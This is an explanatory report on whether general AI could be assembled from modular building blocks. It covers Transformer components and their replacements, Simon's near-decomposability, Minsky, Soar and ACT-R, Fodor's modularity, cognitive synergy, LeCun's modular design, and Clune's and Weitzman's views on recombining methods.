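# Modular building blocks in AI research and whether general intelligence could be assembled from them

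## What counts as a building block, and what is being claimed?

A building block in artificial intelligence (AI) research is anything that someone makes and others reuse in their own systems, such as a method, a piece of code, a trained component or a finished model. In *AI-GAs*, an essay on possible routes to general AI, Clune (2019) listed more than fifty candidates, from convolution to curriculum learning, and called the list very partial. Some researchers expect general intelligence to come from accumulating and combining such parts. Others expect it to come from general learning methods trained at scale, or doubt that parts made separately will work together.

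People use the word "part" for things as different as an equation and a chatbot, so the disagreement is hard to follow without a precise definition. A *module* is a part with a defined interface, whose internals can change without requiring changes elsewhere. The *interface* is what the part accepts and returns, and ideally neighbouring parts depend on nothing else about it. *Composition* means connecting modules so that one module's output becomes another's input.

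In neural networks, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) describes a module as something that takes an input, returns an output and stores the numbers it uses to compute one from the other. These numbers are called *weights*, or parameters, and training adjusts them. A module must also supply the gradient of its output, meaning how the output would change if the input changed slightly, because training sends corrections backwards through the network. A module can be one layer, a group of layers or the entire model, and it can contain other modules.

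### A Transformer block taken apart

The Transformer is the network design behind most current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes its text-generating variant as the dominant backbone.

Before the first block, the model cuts the text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. In the original model, each vector had 512 entries, so a ten-token sentence enters the first block as a table of ten rows and 512 columns. The block outputs another table of the same size, which the next block takes as input.

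*Attention* is the part that moves information between tokens. It receives the table and multiplies every row by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. It then compares a token's query with every token's key by taking their dot product, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share:

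$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax function converts the scores into shares, and dividing the scores by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps them from growing too large for training to work well. The original model runs eight of these comparisons in parallel on vectors of 64 entries, and a final matrix combines the eight results back into a vector of 512 entries. A model that generates text also masks later tokens, so each position draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

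The *feed-forward network* works on each row alone. It receives one vector, widens it from 512 entries to 2,048, sets the negative entries to zero and narrows the result to 512 again:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The feed-forward layer holds most of a transformer block's weights. With a vector width of $d$ and an inner width of $4d$, its two matrices hold $8d^2$ weights, while the four attention matrices hold $4d^2$. This agrees with *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), which gives the feed-forward share as about two-thirds of a model's parameters.

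A *residual connection* wraps each of those two parts. It adds the part's input to its output, giving $x+\text{Sublayer}(x)$. The addition works only if both have the same length, so it fixes the interface for everything inside the block, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

*Normalisation* subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result with learned factors. The number of entries stays the same. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after the residual addition. Modern models usually normalise before attention or the feed-forward network. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) attributes this to more stable training.

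Unmasked attention does not use word order, so shuffling the rows of the table only shuffles the outputs in the same way. *Positional encoding* adds this information. It receives a position's number and returns a vector of 512 entries, made from sines and cosines of different frequencies, which the model adds to the token's vector before the first block. Vaswani and colleagues also tried position vectors learned in training and got nearly identical results, so one method could replace the other with little effect. Many later models instead use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE), which rotate each query and key inside the attention layer by an angle that grows with position. The positional part of a score then depends on how far apart two tokens are.

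### Two replacements in the same block

The feed-forward network has a popular substitute, the *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) layer. It contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router. For a token vector $h$ the router computes one score per expert, keeps the $k$ highest and converts those into shares $g_i$. *AIMER* (2026), a paper on pruning such layers, gives the output as

$$y(h)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{E}(h)} g_i(h)\,E_i(h)$$

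where $\mathcal{E}(h)$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_i(h)$ is what expert $i$ returns. A vector of width $d$ goes in and a vector of width $d$ comes out, so the rest of the block can stay as it was. The cost changes, though. Computation per token grows with $k$, while the number of weights grows with the total number of experts. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip maker's report on one of its open language models, gives 6 active experts out of 128, and 3.2 billion weights in use at a time out of 31.6 billion.

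Attention is harder to replace, since something has to carry information between tokens. Before the Transformer, recurrent networks did this by reading tokens in order and updating a running summary at each step. The most successful kind was the *LSTM* (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its memory cell keeps, discards and passes on. A *state-space layer* is a modern relative. *Mamba* (2023) set out to make such layers competitive on text by letting the update depend on the current input, at a cost that grows only linearly with the length of the text. In the later Mamba-2 layer, which *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) analyses, the state at token $t$ is

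$$H_t=a_tH_{t-1}+\tilde{x}_t b_t^{\top}$$

Here $a_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state remains, and $\tilde{x}_t$ and $b_t$ write the new token into the state. The layer computes all three from the input.

State-space layers save memory on long texts because they keep a state of fixed size, whereas an attention layer has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. NVIDIA (2025) made both substitutions in its Nemotron 3 family. Nano's 52 layers comprise 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 MoE layers and only 6 attention layers, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). In NVIDIA's own tests, Nano generated text 3.3 times as fast as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Transformer of similar size with MoE layers. The company kept a few attention layers because they can route information accurately from any token to any other. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a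 model with 550 billion weights that uses the same hybrid design, so the combination isn't confined to small models.

The interface that the code checks is the shape of the vectors passing between layers, but the parts of a network can also depend on each other in ways that shape doesn't capture. Mamba layers process tokens in order and so carry positional information implicitly, and NVIDIA therefore left RoPE out of the remaining attention layers. Swapping in Mamba layers made RoPE unnecessary even though the vectors kept their shape.

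### What training adds

All of this describes a block's design, but a block does nothing useful until it is trained. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large general body of data, usually by predicting the next token, before anyone adapts it to particular tasks. Researchers measure the computation used in training in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Vaswani and colleagues' larger model took $2.3\times10^{19}$ FLOPs to train.

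A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to the resources spent on training it. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the simplest form, $L\propto C^{-\kappa}$, where $L$ is the loss (how badly the model predicts), $C$ is computation and $\kappa$ is a positive exponent. If $\kappa$ were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the loss by about 11%. The same paper notes that these curves carry over surprisingly well from one architecture to another, which is part of why advocates of scaling worry less about the exact choice of parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that the laws are empirical regularities and may break down beyond the observed range.

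### Four levels of building block

The attention formula and a downloaded chatbot are both building blocks, but reusing them takes quite different things.

- A method is an idea that somebody can write down, such as the attention formula or the routing rule of an MoE layer. To reuse it, a team has to implement it and then train something with it.
- A code component is a working implementation: for instance, a library class that builds a Transformer block at whatever width the caller asks for.
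- A trained component carries learned weights but isn't a complete system. Examples are the body of a pretrained model, to which someone attaches a new output layer, and an adapter, a small set of added weights that gives a pretrained model a skill.
- A whole model or agent arrives complete, and other systems use it from outside, often through text alone. NVIDIA had the model Phi-4 clean up web pages containing code, had Qwen3 models rephrase documents, and used answers from DeepSeek-R1, all to make training data for Nemotron 3 Nano.

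A component that is reusable at one level may not be reusable at another. Zhang and colleagues note that two networks built from the same code but trained on different data will be different models. They also note that the order of the hidden units within a layer is arbitrary, because reordering them, and the next layer's weights to match, does not change what the network computes.

Layers with interchangeable code may not be interchangeable once they are trained. Suppose a network has two hidden units whose values on some input are 3 and 1, and an output layer that multiplies them by 2 and −1 and adds the results. Its output is 5. A twin network has the same units in the opposite order, so its hidden values are 1 and 3, its output weights are −1 and 2, and its output is also 5. If the first network's output layer is attached to the twin's hidden layer, the shapes fit and no error message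 appears, but the output is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1.

The reverse implication also fails. A team can have Qwen3 rephrase a document without knowing how the model works internally, but this doesn't give them a way to extract that ability and install it in another network.

### Two claims that people run together

Clune describes the usual route to general AI as having two phases, first discovering each of the pieces and then working out how to put them together into one extremely complex machine. He calls this the manual approach and thinks most machine-learning researchers are implicitly following it. The description contains two separate claims: that research progresses by accumulating and combining parts, and that the finished general intelligence will itself consist of separable parts.

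The Transformer is a small example of the research claim holding without the other. Vaswani and colleagues combined residual connections, layer normalisation, attention and the Adam training algorithm, all of which came from earlier papers. They also removed recurrence, so part of the advance came from taking a building block away. But a Transformer trained to translate is a *monolithic* model, meaning that it has layers but no separately made parts for particular skills, such as a grammar module or a dictionary module. Training adjusts all the weights together. Whether specialised parts form on their own inside such a network is a separate empirical question.

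Evolution could be an example of the reverse case. Clune points out that Darwinian evolution produced the human mind. If the mind consists of separable faculties, then the claim about the finished system is true of the one general intelligence known to exist, even though accumulated research played no part in producing it. Clune proposes trying something similar in software, with an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns the architecture, the learning rules and the training environments. He thinks such an algorithm might discover modularity, among other things, for itself. He considers this route more likely than the manual one to reach general intelligence first, though he grants that the manual one might.

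Computer vision shows that one of the two claims can stop holding while the other still holds. According to Clune, engineers spent years designing detectors for edges and textures by hand and used a learning algorithm to combine them. From about 2012, networks that learned the entire task did better, and the handmade detectors disappeared from the finished systems. Researchers kept producing building blocks, but they now designed layers and training methods, like many of the items on Clune's list.

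The contested claim about research is that progress toward general intelligence comes mostly from finding and combining parts, and that more computation and data on a fixed recipe would not be enough. Nobody denies that researchers reuse earlier work. The claim about the finished system has several versions, which differ in the size of the parts. They might be components inside one network or, on what some call the patchwork AGI hypothesis, whole agents, none of which is general alone.

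### What "general intelligence" means

In this report, general intelligence, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), means an AI system's ability to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has defined it in much the same way. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes his definition and rejects it, arguing that a standard built around humans isn't really general and that "cognitive" leaves out physical tasks such as walking.

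Sources define general AI differently. Clune describes it as roughly as smart as humans or smarter, and declines to define it further. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% with tests adapted from human psychology. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems of 2024 and 2025 fall short of this standard because they would have to match such an adult across the full range of abilities. Those systems were strong on knowledge but weak at storing long-term memories, so they could meet a definition that let strengths offset weaknesses.

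The wording matters even more for assembled systems. Suppose a model cannot retain anything from one week to the next, but the software around it keeps a searchable file of notes. The model will fail a memory test on its own but may pass with its notes. In the definition used here, "AI system" covers the whole assembly.

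## Why think that a mind can be built from parts?

The idea that a general intelligence will consist of separable parts is decades older than the Transformer. Much of the case for it goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that most kinds of complex systems consist of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, as a body consists of organs, tissues and cells. He explained this by how complex things come to exist, and illustrated his explanation with a story about two watchmakers.

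### The two watchmakers

Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on, but he has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies per watch.

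Simon supposes a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, and compares the two men in three respects:

- Tempus finishes an attempt with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 44 times in a million. Hora finishes a ten-part unit with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about nine times in ten. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5, so Tempus loses 20 times as much.
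- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every one that Tempus completes.

$$\frac{1}{111}\times 20\times 20{,}000\approx 4{,}000$$

This calculation has Tempus taking about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, which is roughly twice the true ratio, because it counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts. The exact expected number of parts placed to get $n$ in a row without interruption is $((1-p)^{-n}-1)/p$. That gives 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora over 111 assemblies, a ratio near 2,000. At one second per part, Hora finishes a watch in 20 minutes and Tempus in 27 days.

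Hora's advantage depends heavily on the interruption rate. At one interruption per thousand parts, the same formula gives Tempus about 1,720 placements and Hora about 1,120. With no interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster because he has no units to join.

The story shows that stable subassemblies can make construction feasible when unfinished work would otherwise be lost. Simon applied this to evolution, though he warned against taking the numbers seriously. The story assumes that a watch divides into units that hold together, so it doesn't show that intelligence does. It's also unclear that a monolithic network resembles Tempus's watch. Training changes all the weights slightly at each step and usually keeps most of what earlier steps achieved. Engineers also save copies along the way, so they lose hours of work at most if training is interrupted.

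Another of Simon's examples fits the search for AI designs better. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the average falls to about 500, because the person can tell that one dial is right while the other nine are still wrong. The equivalent for AI would be knowing that a memory module is good before the rest of the mind exists.

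### Near-decomposability

Simon also gave a test for whether a system has parts in the relevant sense. A system is *nearly decomposable* if interactions within its subsystems are strong and interactions between them are weak but not zero. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through some total or average.

His example is a well-insulated building where heat passes slowly through the walls between rooms but quickly through the partitions between cubicles within a room. Suppose one room has cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and an identical room has cubicles at 50 and 70. After a few hours, the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 60. Days later, both are at 40. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict later temperatures. Somebody studying the second room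 needs to know only the first room's average temperature, not the temperature of each cubicle.

A module's interface plays the same role as that average. But Simon conceded that very few imaginable systems have this property. Even the economy, one of his own examples, fits only with an exception, because household consumption has strong links to almost every industry. He also suggested that scientists may see hierarchies everywhere partly because other kinds of system are too hard to understand. The same worry applies to minds, which psychologists may divide into memory, perception and reasoning because they couldn't study them otherwise.

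### Minsky's agents and agencies

In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes to build a mind from many small parts, each mindless by itself. He calls these parts *agents*.

Minsky's main example, in *The World of Blocks*, is a child building a tower. An agent called Builder is in charge, but it only switches on other agents. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on top, and End decides when the tower is high enough. Adding a block is too big a job for one agent, so Add calls on Find, Get and Put, which need further agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Minsky calls such a group, considered as a whole, an *agency*. Builder knows how to make towers as an agency, but as a single agent it is little more than a switch and contains no knowledge of towers.

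Agents can also conflict. The child may want to knock the tower down, which is the job of an agent called Wrecker. In Minsky's scheme, a long conflict between Builder and Wrecker weakens Play-with-Blocks, the agent above them both, and a rival such as hunger may then take control. Minsky also held that managing agencies can't deal with every detail inside their subordinates and must work from summaries, so most connections run between neighbouring levels. The design therefore requires near-decomposability.

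*Examining the Society of Mind* recounts how Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students built a robot in the late 1960s that looked at block structures through cameras and copied them with a mechanical hand. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs, and Minsky said it led him to his ideas about societies of mind more than anything he had learned about psychology. The robot is decent evidence that even a toddler's skill can require a lot of machinery, but much weaker evidence that the same agents could combine to do something quite different, such as follow an argument. Minsky set out the theory in prose and diagrams, so nobody could test this by running it.

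### Newell's complaint, and two architectures

Allen Newell, Simon's longtime collaborator, thought that psychology had a related problem. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973), he commented on conference papers he admired. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were investigating and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. He doubted that another thirty years of equally good papers would add up to an account of the mind.

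One of Newell's cases concerned people who hear different items in each ear at the same time. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. Researchers had studied why for eighteen years and published hundreds of papers, and Newell was confident that the newest explanation would not settle the question either.

He thought the problem was that psychologists had models of memories and mental operations but no model of the *control structure*, which determines what happens next. He compared this to having a programming language's arithmetic operations without its rules for ordering, repeating and branching. People can do the same task by several methods, so without a theory of control, somebody can always propose another method that fits the data. This is an objection to building a mind from parts even if minds do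 have parts, because people can discover every part correctly and still not know how to connect them.

Newell suggested building models complete enough to perform the experimental task, studying one complex activity such as chess in full, or writing a single program that could do many tasks. He thought AI was doing better than psychology, because new programs did what earlier ones had done and more. As Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts, the single program became his main focus. He developed a general problem-solving system called Soar, presented it as a *unified theory* of cognition, and worked on it until his death in 1992.

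Soar is a *cognitive architecture*, meaning a fixed arrangement of memories, control and learning that stays the same from task to task while the knowledge inside it changes. *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) dates the first version to 1982 and lists the memories of the current one. Procedural memory holds if-then rules, semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory holds records of past experience. A separate working memory holds the present situation and goal. *Score* (2023) describes the cycle that connects them:

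1. Input brings new perceptions into working memory.
2. In elaboration, the rules whose conditions match the situation fire. They add conclusions and propose *operators*, which are candidate actions.
3. In the decision phase, Soar picks one operator.
4. In application, that operator changes working memory.
5. Output sends any commands to the outside world.

*NL2GenSym* (2025) illustrates the cycle with the water jug puzzle. In a common version, one jug holds five gallons, another holds three, and the goal is exactly one gallon in the smaller. Both start empty, so Soar's rules propose filling either. If no rule prefers one of them, Soar has reached an *impasse*. It creates a subgoal of choosing between them and runs the same cycle on it, for instance by trying each move in memory. To get one gallon, Soar can fill the small jug, empty it into the large one, refill it, and pour until the large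 one is full. Soar then stores a rule that prefers filling the small jug in that situation, so the impasse won't recur. This form of learning is called *chunking*.

The psychologist John Anderson led the development of ACT-R, which has similar parts but a tighter bottleneck. Its modules for vision, movement and memory communicate through small buffers that each hold one item, and one rule fires at a time. In Soar, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), working memory has no such limit. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) describes ACT-R as having a symbolic level and a subsymbolic one. The symbolic level contains facts and rules, and the subsymbolic level contains numbers that determine, among other things, which fact comes to mind. The basic activation of a fact $i$ is

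$$B_i=\ln\sum_j t_j^{-d}$$

where $t_j$ is the time since its $j$-th use and $d$ is usually 0.5. A fact used 4 and 25 seconds ago scores $\ln(0.5+0.2)=-0.36$. A fact used once, 100 seconds ago, scores $\ln 0.1=-2.30$ and is slower and less likely to come to mind.

These systems had some successes. *Xapagy* (2011) says that Soar has a history of successful commercial use. In 1997, a Soar program called TacAir-Soar flew simulated American aircraft in a large military exercise. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) describes a Soar agent that learns new verbs from a human instructor and uses chunking to store how to carry out each one. ACT-R produced detailed predictions of human timing and errors, and led to the Cognitive Tutor, a program that teaches algebra. In a large trial, John Pane and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found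 no benefit in the tutor's first year of use, but in the second year, high-school students who used it scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than those who didn't.

None of this came near the range of tasks that people can do. Soar and ACT-R addressed Newell's complaint about control, but people still had to supply most of the knowledge for each new task, often by writing rules. Soar also became less uniform, as its developers added semantic and episodic memories to what had been a single long-term memory made entirely of rules. Recent work gets the missing knowledge from language models. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. Soar then provides control and a readable memory, but most of the breadth comes from a monolithic model.

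### Is general reasoning a module?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that some parts of the mind are modules but that general reasoning is not. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he used the word more strictly than engineers do. His modules each handle one kind of input, work automatically, and are *informationally encapsulated*, meaning that they can't draw on everything else the person knows. For example, two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. They still look unequal after people measure them and find that they are equal, so vision seems not to use what the viewer has learned.

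Fodor thought that reasoning about what to believe works differently, because any fact might be relevant to any question. Someone wondering whether a neighbour is at home might consider the car in the drive, a wedding the neighbour mentioned last month, or a train strike on the news. Fodor also argued that how well the evidence supports a belief depends on the person's beliefs as a whole, such as which conclusion would leave the simplest overall picture. In Simon's terms, reasoning would be like a building with hardly any insulation between its rooms, since any belief could affect any other.

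Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby defend the opposite view, *massive modularity*, according to which specialised mechanisms make up most or all of the mind, including reasoning. They argue that a general-purpose learner would face too many possibilities to learn anything useful in time. They add that choosing food, finding a mate and avoiding predators have different criteria for success, so natural selection would have favoured separate solutions.

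Evolutionary psychologists' best-known evidence for specialised mental modules comes from a card puzzle. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and hear a rule: a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They must pick the cards that could reveal a violation. The answer is A and 7, and usually fewer than a quarter of people get it. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, and the cards show drinks and ages, most people answer correctly. Leda Cosmides explained this difference by a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. Dan Sperber and colleagues later produced similar improvements with rules unrelated to cheating, by making the relevant cases easier to notice, so the experiment gives only limited support to a cheat-detection module.

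Fodor replied in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) that a cheat detector can start work only after something has recognised the situation as a social exchange. That recogniser has to examine every kind of situation, so it must be more general than the module it serves. H. Clark Barrett, an anthropologist, answered that modules don't need such a recogniser. They could behave like enzymes in a cell, all exposed to a common pool of information and each reacting only to what fits it. I think this reply is sound but incomplete. Soar's rules already behave in much this way, but such a pool needs a format that all the modules can read, and something still has to settle the outcome when several react at once.

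Even if general reasoning isn't a module in Fodor's strict sense, engineers could still build a reasoning component with a clean interface and replace it like any other part. But Fodor's argument suggests that this component would need access to almost anything the system knows and would contain most of the system's generality. The system would still need it however many specialist components engineers added.

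### Parts that help each other while they work

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, accepts that a general intelligence can have distinct components but denies that they can work in isolation. Under his principle of *cognitive synergy*, different components handle different kinds of knowledge, and when one gets stuck, the others help it partway through its work.

His OpenCog project applied this to several algorithms that share one store of knowledge. When its logic component has thousands of possible next steps in a proof, a component that tracks which items have recently been important can narrow the choice. Another component, which learns small programs from data, may find a pattern that the logic component can use as a premise. The logic component can also save computation by ruling out some candidate programs before they are tested.

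This is much more demanding than passing finished outputs along a chain. Each component has to make its half-finished work available in a form the others can use, so the interface grows and the components depend more on each other's internals. Testing also becomes harder, because a logic component might fail every benchmark on its own but do well with help, while the one that performs best alone might work poorly with other components. Goertzel goes further and argues that a system missing one essential component may show only a small fraction of the full system's ability. Researchers would then see no sign of progress until nearly all the components were right.

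If he is right, separate teams can't simply perfect a memory, a planner and a perception system and join them at the end. But the claim makes failure hard to interpret, since the developers of a disappointing system can always blame a missing part. OpenCog hasn't shown the jump in ability that the principle predicts. The case for synergy therefore rests more on its plausibility, and on how often integration goes wrong in engineering, than on a working example. One possible response is to train the components together so that they learn to cooperate.

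### LeCun's trainable modules

In a position paper, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design for an AI system built from six modules (LeCun, 2022). Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* summarises them. Each module is meant to be *differentiable*, meaning that it can supply gradients as a neural network's layers do. JEPA Wiki's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* lists which modules learn.

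| Module | What it does | Trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Yes |
| World model | Predicts what would follow from possible actions | Yes |
| Cost | Scores how bad a state is for the system | In part |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions | Yes |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | No |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules for the task | Yes |

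The cost is only partly trained because its basic component, the *intrinsic cost*, stays fixed. A second component, the *critic*, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024).

Suppose a robot arm is at position 0 and should be at 10. Perception reports the position, and the actor proposes moving by 4. The world model predicts that the arm will end up at 4, and the cost module scores this as the squared distance from the target, $(4-10)^2=36$. The gradient shows that a longer movement would reduce the cost, so the actor keeps revising its proposal, without moving the arm, until it reaches 10. The arm then moves, perception reports the new position, and the cycle starts again.

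Training the modules deals with part of the knowledge problem that held back Soar, since nobody has to write the rules, but the modules still depend on each other. If the world model wrongly predicts that the arm moves 25% further than commanded, the actor will choose a command of 8 because its predicted cost is zero, and the arm will stop short. An actor trained with that world model may learn habits that suit the model's errors, and those habits could be wrong with a better world model. The format of the data passed between perception and the world model is also learned, so replacing either module could fail in the same way as swapping layers between the twin networks.

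The configurator has the hardest job because it must prepare all the other modules for whatever task comes up. This requires something close to the general judgement that Fodor thought no module could provide. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

His research has concentrated on perception and the world model. Both rely on a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts a learned summary of the missing or future part of its input instead of every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable detail. In 2025, his colleagues at Meta used a JEPA called V-JEPA 2 to plan how robot arms should move to reach a goal shown in a picture. This is the closest published test of the design, but it is only a partial one, because the cost function was just the distance between the predicted state and the goal, and the system found its actions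 by sampling many candidates instead of using a trained actor.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion before it had a product or a research result of its own. The same article describes VL-JEPA, a model for images and text that he and several future AMI employees published in December 2025. With 1.6 billion weights, it reportedly matched the best 2-billion-weight models at understanding images and needed about a third as many decoding operations. The saving is useful but provides little evidence about whether six modules can work together.

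Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that by June 2026, preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but also showed that current models remained brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September, the company's vice-president for world models said it was still in a "research and building phase". Neither V-JEPA 2 nor VL-JEPA includes a configurator.

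## Could accumulating methods lead to general intelligence?

Work on LeCun's design has so far improved one or two of the six modules and left joining them for later. Clune thinks most machine learning research proceeds this way. In describing the manual approach, he mainly warns about the later stage of connecting all the parts.

### Clune's two phases

Clune assigns most papers to Phase One, the discovery of the pieces, because a typical paper introduces or refines a single building block, such as an activation function or a better way to set a network's starting weights. These papers rarely mention that their block is useful for general AI only if someone combines it with all the others.

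His table of candidates has 58 entries. He asks how long it will take to find the right version of each, and how many essential pieces nobody has invented yet. But even with every piece in hand, he expects Phase Two, putting them together, to be extraordinarily difficult, for four reasons:

- The pieces can go together in a huge number of ways.
- They interact, so a version of a module that works well with some building blocks may work badly with others.
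- Each piece is likely to be a black box. If a machine with a hundred of them performs poorly, its builders may not be able to tell which one to adjust.
- The work might take a very large team years or decades, as the Apollo programme did, while academic careers reward small teams that publish a few papers a year.

Interaction is probably the most serious of these, because it prevents a team from finding the right parts one at a time, as the clicks in Simon's safe would allow. Suppose a lab has two memory modules, A and B, and two planners, X and Y. A scores 60 with X and 55 with Y, while B scores 50 with X and 90 with Y. A team that starts with planner X will choose memory A. If it then tries planner Y with memory A, the score falls to 55, so the team goes back to X. Each choice is sensible, but the team ends up with a system that scores 60 and misses the one that scores 90. It could avoid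 this by testing all four combinations, but with dozens of parts there would be too many to test.

The most ambitious efforts Clune mentions combined about six to thirteen building blocks. He notes that even in these, researchers couldn't measure what each block contributed, let alone try other arrangements.

However, researchers can combine parts as they go. The Transformer's designers combined attention, residual connections and normalisation into a working model, and other teams then replaced its parts one or two at a time, with rotary embeddings, mixture-of-experts layers or Mamba layers. Each working model serves as one of Hora's stable units, so nobody has ever had to combine all 58 entries at once. The organisational obstacle has also shrunk since 2019, as the largest labs now assign hundreds of people to a single model. Some entries may never need a separate part. Theory of mind is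 on the list, for example, but language models can answer many questions about what other people believe without a module built for it.

Step-by-step improvement selects parts that help the current system, so it could miss a pair like memory B and planner Y, which work well only together. If Goertzel is right about cognitive synergy, the most important combinations are of this kind.

Clune expects the manual path to produce the more useful systems in the near and middle term, just as handmade visual features gave the best results before 2012. He favours AI-generating algorithms partly because they could use whatever computation becomes available, but he is highly uncertain about which path will reach general intelligence first.

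### How fast combinations multiply

Clune treats the number of possible combinations as an obstacle, but some economists see it as the reason progress can continue. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. Successful combinations can then be combined again. The optimistic case for accumulating AI methods is similar, because each new method could be combined with every existing one.

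With $n$ parts, the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten parts give 45 pairs, Clune's 58 entries give 1,653, and a thousand parts give 499,500. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If a combination can include any number of parts, 58 parts allow $2^{58}$ combinations, about $2.9\times10^{17}$. At one test per second, trying them all would take nine billion years.

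Progress still doesn't accelerate without limit in Weitzman's model, because it takes work to find out whether a combination is any good and to turn it into something usable. The main theme of *Recombinant Growth* is that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to process ideas rather than the supply of them.

A simplified version of the reasoning shows why. Suppose a lab has a budget $J$ and spreads it evenly over $H$ untested pairs, so that each gets $J/H$. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that a pair succeeds when the lab spends $x$ on it. This chance is zero if the lab spends nothing, and further spending on the same pair brings diminishing returns. The expected number of successes is

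$$H\,p\!\left(\frac{J}{H}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;p'(0)\,J\qquad\text{as } H\to\infty$$

where $p'(0)$ is the chance of success per unit of spending when the spending is very small. The number of pairs has dropped out of the limit, but the budget is still there.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 days of work and $p(x)=0.1\,(1-e^{-x})$, so that even a thorough effort succeeds only one time in ten. With 100 pairs, the lab can spend ten days on each and expects 10 successes. It expects 63 with 1,000 pairs, 95 with 10,000, and just under 100 with a million. Adding more pairs can't raise the expected number above 100, but doubling the budget doubles that limit to 200.

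In AI, testing a combination usually means training a network with it, so computing time and the attention of people who can interpret the results limit how many combinations researchers can test. If Weitzman's model applies, inventing more parts helps a lot while researchers are short of things to try, but very little afterwards. Progress then depends on less demanding tests, more computing time and expert attention, or better guesses about what to test.

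Guessing matters because most combinations are useless. Economists tell a story that George Akerlof responded to one such calculation by asking how many of the combinations were like chicken ice cream. In the example above, if only one pair in a thousand could ever work instead of one in ten, the maximum number of successes would fall from 100 to one. Experienced researchers do much better than random choice, but their judgement doesn't automatically improve as the list of parts gets longer.

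The model also doesn't predict which inventions recombination will produce. Weitzman wanted to explain economic growth, and an economy can keep growing whether or not any particular invention ever appears. A steady flow of useful combinations would benefit AI research, but it wouldn't show that general intelligence is one of them.

### Many small tools or a few deep insights

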